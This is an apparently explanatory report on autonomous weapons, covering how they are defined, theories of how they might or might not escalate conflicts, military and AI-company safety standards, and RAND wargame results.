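# Autonomous weapons, escalation, and the effect of competition on AI safety cooperation

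## What autonomous weapons, escalation and safety standards are

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator once it is activated. Militaries have owned a few weapons that arguably fit this definition since the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have since enabled software to recognise more kinds of objects. Critics fear that autonomous weapons will start wars or make them larger. Many of them also fear that rivalry between states, and between the companies that build the most capable AI models, will weaken the safety rules that both ought to share. Both fears involve terms that specialists define narrowly and that public debate often conflates.

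### Where a human can stand in an attack

An attack is a series of steps that begins with finding a target and ends with hitting it. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the military calls this series the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or "kill chain". For example, if a small, fast boat turns towards a warship at night, a person or machine has to detect the boat, identify it as hostile or harmless, decide whether to attack it and, if so, fire.

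If the warship has a remotely piloted drone overhead, an operator watches the camera feed, judges what the boat is, and releases the weapon. The drone is an uncrewed system because nobody is aboard, but it is not an autonomous weapon, even if the autopilot does all the flying. If the warship has a decision-support system, software combines the radar track with other data, labels the boat a probable attacker and recommends firing. An officer then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

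An automatic defence system does more of the work itself. US Navy ships carry a gun called Phalanx as a last defence against incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) explains that crews can set it to acquire and engage missiles automatically because they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval. A similar gun set to protect against boats would fire at anything that came too close too fast, unless a crew member stopped it in time. Finally, the warship might have launched an armed drone an hour earlier, with instructions to search a stretch of sea and attack boats of a certain type. The drone could then find and attack the boat without anyone on the ship knowing that the boat was there.

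| System | Detect | Identify | Decide | Fire | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Operator, through sensors | Operator | Operator | Operator | In the loop |
| Decision-support system | Software | Software proposes, officer checks | Officer | Crew | In the loop |
| Automatic defence system | Machine | Machine | Machine, within preset limits | Machine | On the loop |
| Armed drone on independent patrol | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Out of the loop after launch |

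The labels in the last column come from a scheme that Leys credits to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. A human "in the loop" selects and engages the targets. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that does so and can override it. When the human is "out of the loop", the machine works unsupervised. The US Department of Defense uses roughly parallel categories: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out that these categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. The American CAPTOR mine, a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater for the sonar signature of an enemy ship, is therefore more autonomous than a far more advanced drone whose pilot approves every shot.

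A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore also an autonomous weapon, of the supervised kind. Unlike the patrolling drone, it stays on its ship and shoots only at things that approach, so the crew knows where it will fire and roughly at what. An earlier version of the Department of Defense rules turned those limits into policy. It allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select human beings as targets.

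Semi-autonomous weapons are harder to distinguish from autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. The 2026 Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against such a formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a human has still selected them.

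### Why states have no agreed definition

The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Other governments word their definitions differently, and the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that international forums had not agreed on one.

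In September, states came closer to defining autonomous weapons but did not agree on a full definition. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss these weapons in Geneva, adopted an expert group's report by consensus. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on "the basic elements for defining" the weapons. The group's chair called the key paragraph a "working characterization" shortly before its adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, and Turkey stated for the record that it considered the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the treaty's members ended their review conference in November without a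 mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The disagreement affects which weapons count as autonomous. On the chair's account, classification depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission alone, but reports that its operators make the final decision on each attack. The Altius would therefore count under a test based on capability but not under one based on how soldiers use it.

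Governments have also argued over the word "lethal", which appears in the official name of the talks. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, some object that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of it, and that an autonomous weapon may also destroy a radar or a bridge. Another difficulty is deciding how much a human must specify in advance. The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) counted a weapon as autonomous even when an operator had set the parameters of the target. The chair later drew a similar line, saying that attackers have chosen the target if they picked out a particular formation themselves, but not if they named only a class of objects for the machine to pick from.

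### Escalation and the conditions that favour it

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict, and a single act can increase both. Vertical escalation means greater intensity, as when a state moves from sinking ships to bombing ports, or from conventional to nuclear weapons. Horizontal escalation means a wider area or more participants, as when fighting spreads to a neighbouring country.

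Specialists also classify escalation by intention. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguish three kinds.

- Deliberate escalation is what a state intends: a government that is losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to force its enemy to stop.
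- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory: an air force bombs a radar to protect its pilots, unaware that the enemy relies on the same radar for warning of a nuclear attack.
- Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody intended: a patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and sinks it, and the boat's government retaliates.

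SIPRI also counts unauthorised acts, such as an officer firing without orders, as accidental. Autonomous weapons can produce any of the three. Escalation is inadvertent if the commander wanted the drone to attack but misjudged the enemy's reaction, and accidental if the commander never wanted that target attacked. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which happened, partly because a government that attacked on purpose may blame the software.

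Whether a single incident grows into a war depends partly on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Crisis stability is poor when two states keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy them, because each has reason to fire before it loses the chance. If the missiles are well hidden, both states can afford to wait and find out what happened. SIPRI defines the related idea of strategic stability more narrowly, as the absence of any incentive to launch the first nuclear strike.

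The security dilemma works more slowly, and in peacetime as well as in a crisis. One state's defensive preparations make others feel less safe, so they arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attackers have the advantage over defenders. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies this to the United States and China. Both keep their autonomous weapons secret, so neither can easily judge what the other's are for. The paper concludes that if there is also an advantage to moving first, the two countries are in what Jervis called the "doubly dangerous" case. The secrecy is clear, but the advantage of moving first is more of an assumption, since cheap autonomous weapons may help a defender just as much.

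Automation bias is the tendency of individuals to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Leys gives the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system involved in several friendly-fire incidents during the Iraq War. The army had trained its operators to trust the software when threats arrived faster than a person could react. Training and lack of time explain some of that trust, so the case is only partly an example of automation bias, but it shows a weakness in the table above. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally in the loop but has little more control than a sailor supervising an automatic gun. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, goes further and proposes that militaries treat the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

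### What a safety standard is

A safety standard is a shared requirement for testing, safeguards or human control that a system must meet before or during use. Soldiers and AI developers use the phrase to mean rather different things.

For a military, a safety standard governs a weapon and the people who use it. The main American example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It calls for testing and, according to a Department of Defense summary, requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless a specific exemption applies. It also sets limits on use and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that they had left it vague on purpose because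 the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.

The government that sets such a standard can also change or waive it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to waive them only rarely. On June 5, 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. International standards are even weaker. During the September negotiations in Geneva, states cut the references to predictability and reliability from the final report (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026), but the report kept a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

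Safety standards at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, govern models that may have millions of users and no fixed purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. Each framework defines risk thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It also commits the company to evaluations, which test whether a model has reached a threshold, and specifies the safeguards required before release, such as filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model.

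Different people control the two kinds of standard. Defence ministries write the military rules and commanders apply them, but the law of armed conflict still applies if a ministry changes its policy. A company writes its own framework, and its executives and board judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can usually amend the framework too, although some legislatures have begun to impose legal duties. A model can therefore pass every test its developer sets and still be unfit to choose targets, because nobody tested it for that. The two systems came into conflict in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

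### The two claims

The escalation claim is a testable version of the fear about war: other things being equal, a confrontation between states is more likely to turn violent, intensify or spread when at least one side uses autonomous weapons than when humans select every target.

Sacks argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes fighting politically easier, because fewer people on one's own side will die. That may be true, but it applies equally to remotely piloted drones. Evidence about drones in general can help show what happens when nobody is aboard, but isolating the effect of autonomy requires comparing weapons that select their own targets with weapons whose targets people select. The claim that autonomous weapons increase escalation would be doubtful if wargames, simulations and real incidents showed no more escalation with them than with comparable weapons under human control.

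The competition claim is that states and frontier AI companies adopt fewer or weaker shared safety standards, and abandon more of their existing ones, when they face stronger competition. Establishing this requires evidence that competition made the difference, such as a standard that changed when a rival pulled ahead, or decision-makers who gave the rival as their reason. A broken promise alone is not enough. A company may drop a rule because it proved unworkable or because new tests showed a smaller risk, and a government may drop one because an election brought in a party that dislikes regulation. Rules that survive intense competition count against the claim.

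People who make the two claims attribute both hasty deployment and weak rules to rivalry. According to Leys, as combat speeds up and the advantage of acting first grows, militaries have an incentive to build autonomous weapons now and "ask strategic questions later". On this view, the same pressure leads militaries to field poorly tested weapons and stops governments from agreeing on how to test them.

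Yet either claim could be true without the other. Two states might agree on strict testing and keep to the agreement, but their reliable and lawful weapons could still react to each other too fast for anyone to halt a clash. Or competition might severely weaken AI companies' safety frameworks, while autonomous weapons, used mainly to shoot down missiles and drones, made international crises no more dangerous.

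## Why autonomous weapons might escalate conflicts, and why they might not

The case that autonomous weapons escalate conflicts is based more on reasoning than on experience. Five arguments recur in the literature, about speed, political consequences, the advantage of striking first, signals of restraint, and nuclear forces. Any of them could be wrong without undermining the others, and they do not all have the same remedy. For example, a force that survives a surprise attack because it needs no orders from headquarters may also be one that headquarters cannot reach to stop.

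### Flash war

A "flash war" is a battle that grows out of machines reacting to machines. The name alludes to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices into a sudden plunge. The argument has three premises:

1. Two hostile forces have both authorised their weapons to fire back without asking.
2. Each side's weapons treat the other's reply as a fresh attack.
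3. The exchange runs faster than any commander can follow it.

If all three hold, a trivial incident can become a large battle before either government has decided to fight.

Leys gives reasons to doubt that testing would remove the danger. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go player in 2017, later played games against itself that experts found alien. A weapon that develops tactics similarly might shoot first as part of a plan that nobody on its own side foresaw. If commanders insisted on complete predictability, an adaptable enemy would exploit it. Experience would also help less than usual, because competition leads militaries to keep replacing the systems that commanders have learned to understand. Investigators could use an onboard recorder to explain a clash afterwards, but by then the clash might already have started a war.

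#### Illustration: a growing exchange

Suppose a patrol drone fires a shot with 1 unit of force, and every reply is 1.5 times as strong as the attack before it. The tenth reply is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as strong as the original shot, and by then the two sides have used about 171 units of force in total. If a reply comes every three seconds, the exchange reaches this point in half a minute.

Now suppose that each government lets its weapons use no more than 10 units in total before a person must renew their authority. One side uses up its allowance on the fifth reply and the other on the sixth. Together they cannot use more than 20 units, however fast the weapons are. In this simple model, a limit on just one side would also end the exchange, because the other side's weapons act only in reply.

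An exchange of fire escalates when each reply is larger than the last, however fast the replies come. If each reply were 0.8 times the size of the one before, the tenth would be about 11% of the size of the original shot, whether the exchange took seconds or weeks. Speed matters because it leaves nobody time to change that ratio once the shooting has started.

People therefore choose the multiplier and the cap beforehand, and governments have strong reasons to choose cautiously. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) objects that many warnings about AI assume leaders will give up control over escalation, which they normally guard closely. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, adds that militaries want weapons that work, which rules out weapons that start unwanted battles.

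The comparison with finance is also loose. A trading program can sell thousands of times a second, but a drone has to fly to its target, and many drones can attack only once because they explode on arrival. Some automatic weapons also give a rival's machines nothing to react to. Two hostile warships could pass each other with their Phalanx guns in automatic mode without either firing, because the guns fire only at things that approach.

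Caps have drawbacks, however. A commander who expects the enemy's cap to be higher will want to raise his own, and a real enemy may keep attacking after the replies stop. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre considered a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but "circuit breakers" vital. A stock exchange can use circuit breakers to halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt two hostile militaries, so each has to limit itself or both have to agree on limits. Flash war is most plausible where the two sides have done neither and keep large automated forces within range of each other.

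### Fewer soldiers at risk

Sacks argues that fighting becomes politically easier once machines replace soldiers. If he is right, governments will use force more often, and some of those extra uses will grow into wars.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, while assuming that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional forces. They still expect more "low intensity" conflicts between states of similar strength, any of which might widen. A state that invades a weaker one faces less opposition at home because fewer of its soldiers die. The weaker state cannot deter a robot army by killing soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination. These risks grow as the software improves, because more capable weapons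 can replace more soldiers.

The money at risk in a conflict matters as well as the lives. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the manufacturer Kratos, which puts the price of its Valkyrie combat drone at $2 million to $5 million, less than a crewed aircraft and less than some missiles.

The worry about small conflicts resembles an older idea in nuclear strategy, the "stability-instability paradox". According to *Revisiting the Stability-Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons deter nuclear use but may bring a "spate of smaller wars". Neither Waltz nor Jervis was confident that governments could keep such wars small. Autonomous weapons would lead to more of these wars if they made them easier to start.

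The strongest objection is still that governments do not need autonomy to carry out raids with little risk to their own people. Leys points out that the United States can already do this with stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that machines create a "moral hazard", meaning that decision-makers take bigger risks when they do not bear the consequences. But its examples are drones it classes as automated, a category that includes remotely controlled aircraft, so they are weak evidence about the effects of autonomy itself.

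Autonomy could still let governments run larger operations. A remotely piloted Predator needs several operators and a working radio link. Leys describes an American research project, CODE, that aimed to let one person oversee a group of drones, or to do without a direct operator altogether. If it worked, a government could fight a long campaign with few people, even where the enemy was jamming its signals. That would be an advantage over today's drones, though more clearly for large or long operations than for a first raid.

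Governments also face less pressure to retaliate when they lose an aircraft with no one aboard. Leys imagines an American drone ramming a Chinese one over disputed islands and expects both governments to respond more mildly than if a pilot had died. Participants in wargames have shown similar restraint over the loss of remotely piloted aircraft. But governments that fear such losses less may send more patrols, so Leys concludes that these crises may become "more likely but less dangerous". The effect on the total risk of war depends on which change is larger. If clashes became three times as frequent but each was a quarter as likely to lead to war, the risk would fall.

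The link between casualties and politics also varies by country. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, an American research organisation, models two major powers in confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the odds of success, cutting the economic costs or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. It also tested Russian public opinion on a hypothetical intervention and found that robots made no significant difference to support for it. This counts against the premise about public opinion, at least in Russia. Autocrats may have a different reason to want robots. Horowitz suggests that they distrust their own soldiers, and that loyalists at a central command post could run a large robotic force.

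Researchers also disagree about how many states could act on these incentives. Leys expected in 2018 that only the most advanced militaries would soon have autonomous weapons good enough to matter against a major power. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect them to spread widely. They report at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The models vary greatly in autonomy, but computing hardware is not a major obstacle. The computer aboard the V-Bat, an American drone built to fly in swarms, has about one forty-eighth of the performance that triggered American export controls on chips in 2023.

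Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that militaries not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence beside them. This would keep some soldiers in danger and so preserve part of the political deterrent to war. They also want governments to disclose more about what the weapons can do and where they are used. Few governments are likely to endanger soldiers to keep war unpopular, so the disclosure proposals look more practical.

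Fujimoto and Benz (2026) build on this work in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They accept its account of the danger without testing whether wars would become more frequent, and concentrate on why treaties would be hard to verify. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but nobody has an instrument that reliably reveals what an AI model will do. They also describe the opposing view that arms control can cause instability by exposing a country's weaknesses or upsetting a balance of power that had kept the peace.

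### The reward for striking first

Autonomous weapons could make a surprise attack more effective. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that warfare will probably shift over the coming decades towards large numbers of networked drones operating together in swarms. A swarm whose drones all arrived together might destroy radars, command posts and parked aircraft before the defender could respond. If both sides believe this, each has more reason to attack first in a crisis.

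#### Illustration: the threshold for striking first

A state in a crisis can strike first or wait. If it strikes, it loses *a*, which includes losses from the enemy's retaliation. If it waits, it loses *b* if the enemy attacks and nothing otherwise. The state estimates the probability of an attack as *p*.

The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *b*, and the loss from striking is *a*. A state that wants only to limit its losses therefore strikes when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

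| Situation | *a* | *b* | Strikes when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before autonomous weapons | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Swarms make a first strike more effective | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Both sides rely on cheap, dispersed drones that survive attack | 56 | 70 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the swarm destroys more of the enemy's forces before they can retaliate, so *a* falls from 60 to 30 and the threshold halves. A government that put the chance of attack at 40 per cent would now strike, where before it would have waited. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each government has reason to raise its estimate of *p*, and their fear of each other can be enough to push a crisis past the lower threshold.

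Survivable drones have the opposite effect on both numbers. An attacker cannot destroy thousands of drones scattered among sheds and lorries. Enough remain for the defender to retaliate, so *a* rises to 56. The defender also loses less, so *b* falls to 70. A state would then strike only if it were at least 80 per cent sure of being attacked. If striking first brought no advantage, *a* would equal *b*, and the state would wait unless it were certain of an attack.

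The figures are invented, and the model leaves out diplomacy, the risk that the attack fails and any gain from victory. But it shows that whether autonomous weapons escalate a conflict depends on how much of each force would survive a surprise attack, so knowing that the weapons are fast or numerous is not enough to settle the question.

There is some reason to expect AI to help more of a military's forces survive a surprise attack. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), RAND advises the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception and "mission command", the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to reach it. RAND's concern was winning battles, but a large force that hides well and can fight without its headquarters is also a poor target for a surprise attack.

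AI may also change *p* itself. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that writers on AI and war dwell on risks such as "flash wars" and neglect the advantages in bargaining. A state that can process more information is more likely to spot both dangers and opportunities. Better intelligence might show a nervous government that its rival's forces are still in barracks, in which case *p* falls. But it might also show that the rival's air defences are down for repairs, which would be an opportunity to attack.

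The most dangerous period may be the transition, when one side has swarms and the other still parks expensive aircraft on a few large airfields. The side with swarms can then gain a great deal by attacking, and the other side knows it. Once both sides have spread out their forces, much of the advantage of attacking should disappear. But warships and air bases are hard to replace with anything small, so some tempting targets will remain.

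### Signals of restraint

Crises often stay limited because each side can show that it is holding back and the other can recognise this. The Forge draws here on the strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, who wrote of "salient limits", lines that both sides recognise and avoid crossing without having negotiated them. A state may attack ships but spare ports, for example, or shoot down drones but leave crewed aircraft alone. Software that classifies objects as threats may have no category for such restraint. And when a machine does cross a line, the other side cannot tell whether a commander ordered it. The Forge concludes that autonomous weapons will fail to recognise restraint and will make errors look deliberate.

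One of Leys's scenarios shows how this could prolong a war. An American drone in the South China Sea classifies a Chinese radar as hostile and attacks it. Both machines are lost, along with any record of why the clash began. In the fighting that follows, each side destroys much of the other's satellite communications. By then the United States has sent out autonomous submarines with orders to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, but a submarine that has not received word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot recall the other submarines, and China leaves the talks because the United States cannot keep its promise to stop shooting.

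Machines can also make threats less believable. Schelling observed that a small American force could not stop an invasion of an ally, but its soldiers' deaths would oblige the United States to fight. Losing robot sentries on the South Korean border would create no such obligation. Leys suggests that if robots replaced American troops, South Korea might doubt American protection and arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The United States could restore its credibility by programming the robots to attack automatically and cut off contact with their commanders, but then a software fault or a large military exercise might start a war.

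Autonomous weapons also make mistakes harder to explain. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments usually clear up misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. An AI system can fail in ways that its makers cannot explain, so a government may be unable to convince its rival of what went wrong or guarantee that it won't happen again.

But leaders who want to avoid war can use this uncertainty. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia blames its autonomous targeting system. Turkey demands that its NATO allies retaliate. The United States, which does not want to fight Russia, can treat the attack as an accident and ask for inspections, whether or not the Russian account is true. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes, but accepts that a government might retaliate anyway to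 protect its credibility.

The two scenarios begin with much the same uncertainty about who or what fired, but end differently because the governments wanted different things. In the Turkish case, Washington wanted a way to avoid escalation. In the South China Sea, each side was ready to believe that the other had provoked it. Blaming a malfunction would also become less convincing with repetition, and a state that reported one every few months would soon not be believed. A submarine that cannot receive orders is a harder problem, because it could keep fighting even if both governments wanted to stop. Designers could make such weapons disarm after a set time, but this would make them less useful in a long war.

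### Nuclear forces and nuclear decisions

Deterrence between nuclear states depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and let the victim retaliate. States protect them mainly by moving missiles around on lorries and hiding submarines at sea. One argument is that autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely, even if they carry no nuclear warheads, by putting these forces at risk. Autonomous drones and sensors could find the forces, and conventional weapons could then destroy them. A state that expects to lose its means of retaliation has a reason to use them early.

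Horowitz describes a search in which drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their pictures with other intelligence. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. A conventional attack on these launchers or submarines might tempt a government more than a nuclear one. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection that includes Horowitz's article, the attacker might expect its enemy to hesitate to answer conventional weapons with nuclear ones.

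A state could also threaten nuclear forces without meaning to. SIPRI stresses that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. Russia's Iskander launcher, for instance, fires missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An autonomous drone hunting Iskanders in a conventional war could therefore destroy nuclear missiles although nobody had decided to attack Russia's nuclear forces.

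Faster conventional war creates a related danger, Horowitz explains, because leaders may fear that they will be defeated or killed before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting "launch on warning", which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, or by giving field commanders advance authority to launch. Both leave less time to discover a false alarm.

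Horowitz also gives the strongest reply, which is that an attacker who finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it. The launcher may move while the attacker sends its location to a weapon and the weapon travels there. To prevent retaliation, the attacker must find and destroy practically every launcher in a large country at the same moment, while the defender tries to hide them. Submarines are even harder to target, because small underwater drones have little power and water blocks most communication. Even watching the known passages would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

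This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons will soon be able to disarm a nuclear power, but it does less to address the fear that they can. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a RAND report as saying that a system for tracking nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". RAND added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. Governments rarely know exactly what a rival's secret sensors can do, and a nervous government may assume the worst.

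The evidence on decision time is mixed. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz also notes that nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat, because it is one of the main situations in which they would consider using nuclear weapons. Faster conventional war would add to a pressure they already plan for.

### Whether uncertainty makes leaders cautious

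Horowitz argues more broadly that when people do not fully understand a technology, their uncertainty could lead to caution just as well as to the recklessness that pessimists tend to assume. Militaries test critical systems strictly, and the American armed forces have been slow to adopt some AI because they find it hard to validate. An AI system that warns of nuclear attacks cannot be trained on a large set of real ones, so commanders have reason to distrust it.

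The level of trust may also change over time. Horowitz describes three stages:

- In the automation bias period, enthusiasm runs ahead of the technology and people miss its errors.
- In the trust gap period, often after accidents, people trust the technology less than it deserves. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
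- In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

The danger is greatest in the automation bias period, but Horowitz also sees some risk in the period of distrust, because officers might disregard a good system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Training can shorten both periods. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to overconfidence than those who knew more.

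Horowitz thinks a state's interest in automating nuclear tasks depends mostly on how secure it considers its second-strike forces. A government that is sure it could retaliate would gain little from automation and would take on new risks. This fits the behaviour of the United States, which planned its B-21 nuclear bomber to carry a crew and is one of several nuclear powers that have pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear systems such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting for similar reasons.

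The theory is plausible, but it assumes that leaders with second-strike forces believe those forces are still secure against AI, and the argument about nuclear forces puts that in doubt. If sensors improved faster than Horowitz expects, the most cautious states could lose their reason for caution. Horowitz acknowledges this and says that the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim. The theory also concerns nuclear systems, where the stakes make everyone careful. A navy that keeps software out of its warning network may still let its autonomous patrol boats fire with few restrictions.

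### RAND's doubts about a major war

The broadest sceptical review comes from four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, who published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in 2025. They considered six routes from AI to war:

- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack a rival to stop it from gaining such an advantage.
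- AI lowers the human and material costs of war.
- Economic and social upheaval leads governments to seek a distraction abroad.
- AI takes military action that nobody intended.
- Decision-support systems give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Only some of these involve autonomous weapons. The third is close to the argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and the fifth includes flash war. The RAND researchers concluded that none of the six was likely to directly trigger a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises provide further protection. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly predicts that AI will not cause a nuclear war any time soon.

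The war in Ukraine gives this view some support. Both sides have used new technology heavily, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that this technology has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. The paper also offers an interpretation close to Waltz's, in which fear of nuclear war restrains the great powers while they do each other serious harm short of nuclear war.

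RAND's conclusion is compatible with much of what worries Simmons-Edler and colleagues. They predict more frequent small conflicts, which could happen for decades without a major war. Some of the safeguards RAND cites are also stronger than others. Autonomous weapons reduce human oversight by definition, while nuclear deterrence does not depend on who fires a patrol drone's missile. How much protection remains will depend on the limits governments set before a crisis, including where the weapons may operate, how much force they may use and whether anyone can call them back.

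## Wargames and surveys with human participants

Few real crises have involved autonomous weapons, and governments keep much of the evidence about them secret, so researchers have studied invented crises. In a wargame, players take the roles of commanders or officials and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent one of several versions of a story and compare answers across versions. Wargames let researchers observe how people argue their way to a decision, but usually have too few players for statistical analysis. Surveys can have thousands of respondents, but they decide alone and in a few minutes.

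### RAND's game between thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the wargame closest to the flash-war argument. Yuna Wong, its lead author, explained the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game took place in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if the sides made decisions that fast.

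The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, recounted the moves in December 2020:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that supported its decisions. The carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with the missile defences on their warships set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
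3. On instructions from its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was lost.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
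6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

The game escalated until people were killed, though Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards.

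RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves supports the claim that the escalation was inadvertent better than the claim that speed caused it. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, and its opponents responded by killing a crew. But Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine after losing patience, not during an exchange too fast to follow. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation names two other causes: nobody could tell what the objective of China's AI was, and players felt little reluctance to attack machines.

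According to RAND, the players also used autonomy to signal resolve, by changing the autonomy settings of their systems. A crew that lets its missile defences fire without human approval gives up some of its ability to hold back, and a rival who notices may take the crew more seriously. In the Senkaku exercise, the signal provoked no attack, but it failed to deter the blockade that followed.

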